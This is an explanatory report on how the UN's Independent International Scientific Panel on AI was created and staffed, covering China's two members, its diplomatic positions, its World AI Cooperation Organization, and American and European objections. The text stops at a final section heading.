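# Chinese participation in the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

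## How the Panel was created and its members chosen

Two of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), Song Haitao and Wang Jian, are Chinese. The Panel is a United Nations body that reviews research on the benefits and dangers of civilian AI and reports annually to UN member states. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its first members in February 2026.

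China has two members on the Panel, the most its rules allow any country. According to the UN's *Panel Members*, a page with a short biography of each expert, the United States and Germany also have two each, and the remaining 34 members come from 34 different countries. How much the two seats are worth to China is harder to judge, and depends partly on how the UN designed the Panel and chose its members.

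### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

The proposal came from an earlier group of almost the same size, the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened it in October 2023 to work out how the world might govern AI. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* (2024), a summary by a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The members served in a personal capacity, as individual experts rather than representatives of a government or employer. The Advisory Body was temporary and ended its work in September 2024 with a final report.

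*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, based its case for acting through the UN partly on which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, but China had not. Another 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none. The report also raised the concern that the companies running expensive AI laboratories understand the technology far better than most governments do, a gap that a common scientific assessment might narrow.

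The Advisory Body's first recommendation was an international scientific panel, with the UN's climate panel as one precedent. It suggested that the panel have 30 to 50 members, run initially for three to five years, and publish a yearly report, quarterly digests and occasional papers on new risks. For choosing members, it suggested "a mix of Member State- and self-nomination", similar to how the UN had put together the Advisory Body itself. Its second recommendation was a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society, which could discuss the panel's reports.

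On 22 September 2024, three days after the report's launch, the Assembly adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital matters from internet access to data governance. In its chapter on AI, member states took up both ideas, committing to create a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The timing suggests that diplomats had settled on the idea of a panel while the Advisory Body was still finishing its report.

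The Compact left the details open and called for the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead the negotiations. Spain and Costa Rica filled the roles. According to the UN's timeline of the talks, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began on 17 January 2025, and the co-facilitators issued a first full draft on 19 March. Delegates went through that draft five times before the first revision appeared in May, and three more revisions followed by 17 July.

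Despite much drafting, the resolution is only four pages long. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and so adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency". One point of contention was how much say governments should have in the Panel.

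### What resolution 79/325 lays down

The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's main task is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if its members want them. Members synthesise existing research and do not have to run their own experiments. "Non-prescriptive" means that they may tell governments how well a safeguard works but not which law to pass. They can still give strong warnings. The central warning of the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

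The resolution's preamble limits both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain, as the Compact had done. Secretary-General Guterres has not always kept to that limit. When a reporter asked him about AI in the Gaza war, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he called the weaponisation of AI a major concern and said he hoped the Panel would clarify which technologies exist and how people use them.

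Members of the Panel serve in a personal capacity, as members of the Advisory Body did. Guterres described this as being "independent of any government, company, or institution". The requirement applies to their role on the Panel and does not oblige them to give up their jobs, which would be impractical because the post is unpaid. Yutaka Matsuo of Japan chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office, and by Oweke's count four of the 40 members hold their main post at a big American technology firm. A Chinese member with an official post at home would therefore not be the only one with outside ties, though this does not show how freely any of them can speak.

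Every candidate had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect impartiality, and appointed members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, nor does it specify what should happen if one reveals a conflict. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the first report appeared without any declarations from individual members. (Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body.) Readers therefore could not learn from the report what the Chinese members, or any others, had declared. The paper acknowledges that practice elsewhere varies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.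 In September 2026, the headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, announced a UN admission over links to funders of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Panel elects up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, it chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

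Governments have no vote on what the Panel writes. This is the largest departure from the climate panel's intergovernmental model, in which a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure and governments approve the summaries. Resolution 79/325 contains no rules of procedure, so the Panel has to write its own. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates a small secretariat that gives administrative help. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel rules out any UN review or approval of the findings. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and listen to governments' views. A government that wanted to shape a report would have to do so by other means than a vote, such as comments at those briefings.

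Funding is another possible channel. The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget and told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", but encouraged states and private donors to contribute voluntarily and publicly. According to Tucker and colleagues, the first report acknowledges funding from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, but none from China.

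The Panel may not include UN employees or more than two members "of the same nationality or affiliation". For a large country, the nationality limit matters most. It is based on citizenship rather than place of work, so although only two members are listed as American, at least eight hold posts at American universities, including Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton. The affiliation limit corrects this less than one might expect because it applies to each institution separately. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum.

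### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The selection took four and a half months. It began on 25 September 2025 with the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025), which invited individuals to submit an application form and a curriculum vitae of at most three pages, in English, by 31 October. The call sought experts on machine learning, people who apply AI in fields such as health or agriculture, and people who study AI's ethics, governance or effects on society.

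More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and roughly one in 65 got a seat. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO (the agency for education, science and culture) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He called the review independent but did not explain in the statement how the reviewers had ranked people. The same three bodies supply staff for the Panel's secretariat.

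The Secretary-General then had to recommend 40 people. The resolution required him to choose them for their "outstanding expertise" and an interdisciplinary perspective, with a balance of regions and of men and women, and to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. These criteria can conflict, and the resolution doesn't specify how to weigh them, so Guterres had considerable discretion. Ranking candidates by scientific merit alone would probably have produced a different list.

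The Secretary-General sent the list of 19 women and 21 men to the Assembly on 4 February 2026. The Assembly could in principle have refused it. Lennon noted in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, a UN News report, that member states would have "the ultimate say" over membership. But they had eight days to review the names, and they decided on all 40 together. On 12 February the Assembly appointed the whole list in a recorded vote that the United States had requested. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

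### What "due consideration" requires

Under the selection clause, the Secretary-General was to draw up his list "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". This phrase bears directly on the Chinese members, but the resolution does not define it further.

On a plain reading, the Secretary-General had to consider seriously the names that governments put forward, but he did not have to accept any of them. No seats were set aside for government nominees, and an expert without a government's backing could win a place on the same criteria. Under the UN's open call, anyone who failed to submit the form and curriculum vitae by the deadline was ineligible, with no exception for people whom a government had proposed. The developing countries' bloc had argued for governments to have a greater role in nominations than this.

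Governments did nominate candidates. The clearest sign is in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account of the February meeting by UNRIC, a UN information centre, which reports that Ukraine's delegate voiced reservations about an expert "nominated by the Russian Federation". It is less clear how many of the 40 members had government backing, because the UN's list gives their nationalities and biographies but not who proposed them. The list therefore doesn't show whether Beijing nominated Song or Wang. Even a formal nomination would not have made them delegates, because the rule on personal capacity applies to every member.

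### The Global Dialogue and the 2027 review

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York. The Panel presents its report there, and governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Global Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. In an ordinary year, its written product is a summary by two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country.

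The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the Panel's preliminary report. The second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has more to do. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. That may be difficult, since the co-chairs of the first session reported that views still differ on the scope, priorities and even institutional form of such governance.

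Whatever they agree on will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Under the last clause of resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" consider and decide at that review whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Global Dialogue should continue. The clause sets no expiry date, so neither body lapses if governments do nothing, but governments can reopen the mandate about 19 months into the first members' three-year term. The Advisory Body had suggested leaving any extension to a review by the Secretary-General, but the Assembly kept that decision for itself.

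## China's case for assessment under the UN

Chinese officials have backed the Panel and the Global Dialogue since the Assembly created them. They explained why most fully on 25 September 2025, when Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he welcomed the resolution as "a significant step forward" and listed five principles for governing AI.

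### What Chinese officials ask for

Most of the argument rests on the first principle, sovereign equality. Ma argued that every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI and to share in decisions about it on an equal footing, and that developing countries deserve a larger say than they have now. This principle supports working through the UN because all countries have a vote in the Assembly, whereas most had no part in the AI initiatives that the Advisory Body examined.

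The other four principles are international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. On international law, Ma urged governments to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" and to keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". Ma named no country, though Chinese diplomats often use such language about American limits on chip exports. On multilateralism, Ma supported the UN as "the main channel" for AI governance and described common rules and technical standards as the eventual goal.

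"Main channel" has since become China's standard phrase. China's ambassador in Vienna used it in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026), and a senior planning official did so in June, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Ambassador Jia Guide repeated the point on 6 July at the first session of the Global Dialogue. He also defined "digital sovereignty" as countries being able to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

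That is a freedom to buy AI, which suits China because it offers cheap models. At the same session, Beijing presented its low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun set a more demanding goal, telling reporters that every country should acquire the underlying capacity to develop AI for itself (李 and 谢, *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

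China can point to some capacity-building work of its own. It led the Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject, and with Zambia it runs a Group of Friends, an informal circle of interested UN members. *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026) cites four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, with nearly 200 participants from member states. Workshops cannot supply computing power, which the Zambian diplomat Moses Jeres said remains the binding constraint for most African countries. Speaking at a briefing at UN headquarters on 31 July 2026, he attached more weight to the promises of access to computing from a conference in Shanghai two weeks earlier (China Daily, 2026).

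Chinese officials have said much less about the Panel as a scientific body. Ma mentioned it together with the Global Dialogue, as a platform for communication and consensus. Fu said in May 2026 that countries should advance both bodies "to foster broad consensus and deliver practical outcomes", so that AI does not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Consensus is a more natural aim for a meeting of governments than for 40 scientists, who may have good reason to disagree. Neither speech addressed who should choose the experts or what should protect them from pressure, although governments had spent much of 2025 arguing about both questions.

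### The 2025 negotiation over control

In those talks, the developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China. Iraq read out the bloc's statements, and Kenya represented the bloc in the drafting. The bloc's positions were compromises among more than 130 governments, so they show what China was willing to endorse but not what it pressed for inside the bloc. Ma and Fu, speaking for China alone, did not repeat the bloc's main proposal.

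At first the bloc had no design for the Panel. On 17 January 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) spoke mostly about the digital divide, and asked for "a strong intergovernmental foundation" only for the Global Dialogue. A month later it took the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as its model for the Panel. Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries.

On 19 February, the Group of 77 proposed a version of the Panel in which government representatives would form a plenary. Member states would elect a bureau to lead the work, with its seats spread fairly across regions. Independent scientists would staff the working groups after nomination and review like the climate panel's. The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly about developing countries.

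The co-facilitators took a different approach. On 28 February they issued the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the consultations up to then. It provided for independent experts, open nominations and a committee to oversee selection, but not for a plenary or an elected bureau.

On 14 March the Group of 77 replied that it "strongly rejects" the selection committee. It reasoned that such a committee would have no role if states elected the bureau and scientists qualified under agreed criteria. The bloc also asked for fellowships or training programmes attached to the Panel and for full disclosure of its funding. It saw no need for a high-level review of either body.

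Over the next five months the co-facilitators moved towards the bloc and then away from it again:

| Text | Body of governments | Choice of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc's proposal, February and March 2025 | Plenary; states also elect a bureau | Nomination and review, as at the climate panel |
| Elements paper, 28 February | None | Open nominations under a selection committee |
| First draft, 19 March | None | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers |
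| First revision, 15 May | "Plenary on AI", meeting twice a year | A 20-member committee appoints all 40; the plenary elects half the committee |
| Second revision, 4 June | None; Panel briefs the Assembly yearly | Secretary-General proposes a list, with due consideration to state and other nominations; Assembly appoints |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | None; up to two briefings a year | Same procedure, but no mention of state nominations |
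| Final text, 26 August | None; up to two briefings a year | Same procedure, with "due consideration" to state nominations |

The March draft would have let states elect advisers but given them little control over the Panel's work. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the Secretary-General's 20 appointees would have defined the research areas, set up and chaired the working groups, and overseen everything the Panel published. The 40 elected advisers would have contributed to work that the appointees led.

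The co-facilitators came closest to the bloc's model in May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a Plenary on AI that would have been a subsidiary of the Assembly. It would have discussed the Panel's work, offered input and elected ten of the 20 people who appointed the experts. CADE does not list approving reports among its functions, so even this plenary would have been weaker than the climate panel's.

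The co-facilitators deleted both the plenary and the appointment committee 20 days later, in the next version, which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 4 June. A third revision on 24 June returned some influence to governments, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Panel would report to the Assembly up to twice a year, candidates would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and no country could have more than two members.

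On 17 July the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated the fourth revision, which they called the "final draft", under a silence procedure, meaning it would go through unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Its selection clause did not include the limit of two members per nationality or any reference to nominations by member states. If governments had accepted it, the Secretary-General could have listed three or four Chinese experts, or American ones, subject only to the general requirement of geographic balance.

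Both provisions are in the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August, so some government or group evidently reopened the text. The Group of 77 is a plausible candidate for the provision on nominations. It joined the consensus that day, but warned other delegations not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up its core priorities. It put capacity-building first, and also named participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Global Dialogue and continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

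The bloc did fairly well on the secondary points. The Assembly appoints the members, governments can nominate candidates, and donations to the Panel are public. But the bloc did not get the plenary or the elected bureau it wanted, and a review it had called unnecessary will take place in September 2027. That review is now its best opportunity to ask again for an intergovernmental structure.

### Legitimacy and independence

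The bloc explained its reasoning in one sentence in March, saying that the Panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries, has since expanded on this, arguing that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and represent countries in different circumstances. Even excellent findings may have no effect on policy if scientists work in complete isolation from governments. A government that has helped to set the questions and has accepted a summary will also find it harder to dismiss the findings later.

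There was also a more practical interest. The bloc's members make up more than two-thirds of the Assembly. If they voted together, they could decide any election to a bureau, whereas a committee that chose experts on scientific merit might well favour the few countries where most AI research takes place.

However, scientists need to be able to publish evidence that governments dislike. Governments at the climate panel approve summaries by consensus, which lets a few determined delegations hold up a sentence, and Oweke acknowledges that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Assessment cycles are also slow, taking six to seven years at the climate panel and about three at its counterpart for biodiversity. A report on AI that took even three years would be out of date on publication. The bloc wanted annual reports and quarterly digests, but did not explain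 in its February and March statements how a plenary would keep up with them.

Those statements also left open whether the plenary would approve the Panel's text, and much of the dispute is about this. A plenary with that power could soften findings on subjects such as state surveillance. One that only elected a bureau and heard reports could do far less damage, although a bureau elected by governments might still be cautious. According to Oweke, countries of the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", which would explain why even the mild version of May 2025 disappeared. Oweke says the bloc asked only for a "tenuous link" to governments. That description fits the later drafts better than the February proposal, and Oweke had argued one side of the case.

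The opponents of a plenary had the better argument on speed for a yearly report. But their design does less to ensure that governments use the findings, because governments only nominate candidates, appoint the members and comment at two briefings a year.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution, China proposed its own AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea at a conference in Shanghai and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. States signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, nine days after the first Global Dialogue ended.

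According to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), that agreement makes WAICO "an independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN agency. Guterres attended the signing ceremony.

Representatives of 29 countries signed that day, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. TNW also lists Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, and counts ten African and 12 Asian members. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That brought the total to 37. By November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members, which may include a later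 signatory or China itself. Either way, about a fifth of the UN's members have joined.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. According to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), Guo said three days later that China was the first country to do so and would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South.

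Beijing says WAICO supports the UN. Ma said in 2025 that China looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Global Dialogue, and Fu told the July 2026 briefing that China still regards the UN as the main platform. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by Chinese state television, lists three priorities for the organisation: building capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN's role and carrying out the Global Digital Compact. Members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. On formal ties, the report mentions only that members will explore cooperation with the UN and other organisations.

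Critics mostly describe WAICO as a rival to the West, not to the UN. Outlook Business called it a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules by offering an alternative forum, and analysts cited by TNW describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, came closer to expressing concern about competition with the UN at the July briefing. Gill praised the Shanghai conference for making capacity-building an international priority, but also said that "the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

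WAICO poses little threat to the Panel, since neither CCTV's list nor the ministry's summary includes a scientific assessment of AI, but it overlaps considerably with the Global Dialogue. CCTV describes WAICO as a place to hold dialogue, build policy consensus and share best practices, which is close to the Global Dialogue's mandate. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source development. The Global Dialogue's agenda also includes interoperability and open-source models.

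China, as WAICO's founder and host, would have more influence in Shanghai than in Geneva or New York. But the Assembly gave its two bodies no new money, and a developing country that needs computing power has good reason to join an organisation that might provide some. Pakistan's UN ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, welcomed WAICO at the July briefing on roughly those grounds. He said developing countries need access to finished products, and also the data, computing capacity and models to build AI themselves.

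## The American objection and the conditions set by other states

### The vote of 12 February 2026

On 12 February 2026, 117 countries approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN press summary *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. The other 72 member states cast no vote. Most were probably absent rather than opposed, since the Group of 77 endorsed the list that day.

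The Assembly voted only because the United States asked it to. Earlier in the same meeting, it had filled two seats on the UN's inspection unit without a vote, one of them with an American. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the request for a vote, and Mexico regretted that it covered the whole list.

Six months earlier, in August 2025, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote that same day on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of post-Soviet countries, and then cast the only vote against it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had already criticised international efforts to govern AI. The UN's summary does not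 explain why the delegation chose not to force a vote on the Panel.

### What the United States objects to

The American objection predates the appointment of the Panel's members. In late September 2025, the week applications for the Panel opened, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The administration raised the same objection on military AI, which is outside the Panel's remit. In a 2025 text for the Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

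The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted after the September debate that the American tone was new. But the Biden administration had already resisted a central role for the UN in 2024, while governments were drafting the Global Digital Compact, according to Devex, a news site on international development.

Before the February vote, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the Assembly that the Panel and the Global Dialogue were "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". She refused to cede authority to "international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

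Eight days later Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that bureaucracies and centralised control would spoil the benefits of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, with the United States equipping its allies with AI technology.

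The American objection is partly a worry that Beijing, as a member state, could steer whatever authority the UN acquires. It is not about the two Chinese experts on the panel. Lovelace named no authoritarian regime, though China is the obvious candidate. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy action.

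Neither Newsday nor the United Nations summary reports any American remark about Song or Wang. The American objection that the Panel overreaches the UN's mandate would apply whoever its members were, although Lovelace's phrase "as currently constituted" might suggest that different members would have satisfied her. The United States also voted against the entire list, including two Americans, when it could have singled out individuals, as Ukraine did in the same meeting.

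### Weighing the American case

The American objection is strongest on who would bear the burden of common rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the Panel's first report, according to which the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Rules for the most advanced systems would therefore fall mainly on American companies. Yet the United States has only one of the 193 votes in the Assembly, and countries with little AI industry could support strict rules that would place almost no burden on them.

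The Panel's mandate is non-prescriptive, so it cannot regulate anything. American officials could answer that regulation often starts with an official assessment, and some governments do want more than evidence from the Panel. At an Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, the Group of 77 and China asked the co-chairs whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". It also asked how the Panel would address intellectual property as a barrier to sharing technology, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Guterres also looked beyond scientific assessment when he opened the Geneva session in July. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning the most advanced AI, and wanted the Global Dialogue to "give the world direction" (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*).

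Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, turned the bloc down at the June briefing, saying that the Panel makes no recommendations and that politics would quickly overtake it if it did. India, which belongs to the bloc, had just urged the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate. Any global rules would still need agreement among governments, and the United States can refuse, so a UN takeover of American AI is very unlikely. A more realistic worry for Washington is that other governments will cite the Panel's findings when they regulate American products in their own markets.

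The argument about the UN's core missions is weaker. Lovelace's own list of those missions included human rights, and one of the Panel's seven working groups covers human rights, information and democracy. The list also included peace and security, but the United States rejected UN control of AI in that area too, in its text for the disarmament committee.

Supporters of the Panel can also point to its two American members. Vipin Kumar works on data mining and high-performance computing at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer is a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Their membership shows that the UN did not shut Americans out, but it does little to answer the other objections. Like Song and Wang, they serve in a personal capacity and do not formally represent their governments. The complaint about transparency has more substance, because Guterres's appointment statement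 left out how the reviewers had ranked the applicants.

The United States and the Panel also disagree about the science. In September 2025 Kratsios dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. An administration with that view has little to gain from a panel whose first report warns that safeguards are falling behind. CSIS adds that Washington has chosen to shrink the role of international bodies instead of countering China by leading within them. The drawback is that if the bodies carry on regardless, as the Panel and the Global Dialogue have done, China helps to shape them with less American opposition.

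### European conditions and Ukraine's objection

European governments support the Panel but want assurances about its independence. In February, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea, and called independence "essential to its legitimacy". The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members, who had not yet met, to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

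At the June briefing the EU asked what stops members' employers from following the Panel's internal deliberations, and how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to "major tech companies, AI labs, or national research institutes". Co-chair Maria Ressa replied that members keep their disclosures up to date and that the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. Bengio said that any member can refuse to sign off on the finished report, which would then state the disagreement, but that no one can block what the majority wants to publish. Nobody refused to sign off on the first report. These answers cover much of what the British had asked for, although an oral briefing does not replace published procedures.

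Ukraine supported the Panel and joined the statement Cyprus read out, but abstained because of one Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and hardly neutral, but its principle could apply to other members. A rule against managers of state-owned businesses might affect very few, while a broader rule against close links with state institutions would cover Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs a Japanese government committee, and probably both Chinese members. Newsday describes Song as the head of an AI research institute in Shanghai and Wang as a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is a state body. Taken literally,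 the broader rule would even cover Kumar, whose university is public.

A rule that broad would exclude much of the world's expertise, especially in countries where the state runs most research. The resolution's disclosure rule is more workable, provided someone examines what members declare.

No government appears to have raised Ukraine's objection publicly against Song or Wang. The United Nations summary of the February meeting mentions no complaint about either man. The EU's question about national research institutes could cover both men, but the EU named nobody, and the question could apply equally to European members.

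### Geneva and after

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. There were over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. About 30 UN members therefore sent no delegation, although Guterres said in his opening address that 193 nations were taking part.

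The United States sent a working-level speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. She talked about getting people to use AI, offered to share American AI with partner countries, and described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as the only approach to AI security that is agile enough. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she does not mention the UN or the Panel before her remarks break off in mid-sentence. She also did not repeat the attacks of September and February. Microsoft, one of the American companies with most at stake, does not share its government's view of the UN. Its president, Brad Smith, told the same hall later that afternoon that governance had failed to keep pace with AI and that the UN had an "indispensable role" in catching up.

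European ministers were more supportive. Germany welcomed a dialogue "at UN level", Italy called itself a strong supporter of the UN's efforts, and Ireland praised the Panel's first report. The British minister, Seema Malhotra, said that the Panel could give all countries a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The EU's published text, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes it as critical that the Panel work "free of any external pressure or influence". The transcript of Roberto Viola's speech for the EU does not include that passage, which he may have skipped to save time.

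None of these speakers asked the UN to regulate AI. The Dutch minister said that making national rules compatible "does not mean one rulebook for the world". Europe and the United States are closer on this point than the February vote suggests.

The session ended without binding commitments. In their summary, the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, including that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop and govern AI (UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In the consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. China had asked the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", so most governments share its position on this.

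The American position began to soften before Geneva, though more in tone than in substance. In June a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in countries coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg again rejected a global framework on 25 June. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", in which free-market economies develop technology together and no country tries to build everything at home. In August, Tanner and colleagues described no American move towards the Panel.

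Helberg was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined it that week, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Kazakhstan also joined. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations on the Panel, El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva session less than two weeks later, and Kazakhstan signed China's WAICO agreement in July.

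## The Chinese experts and the question of independence

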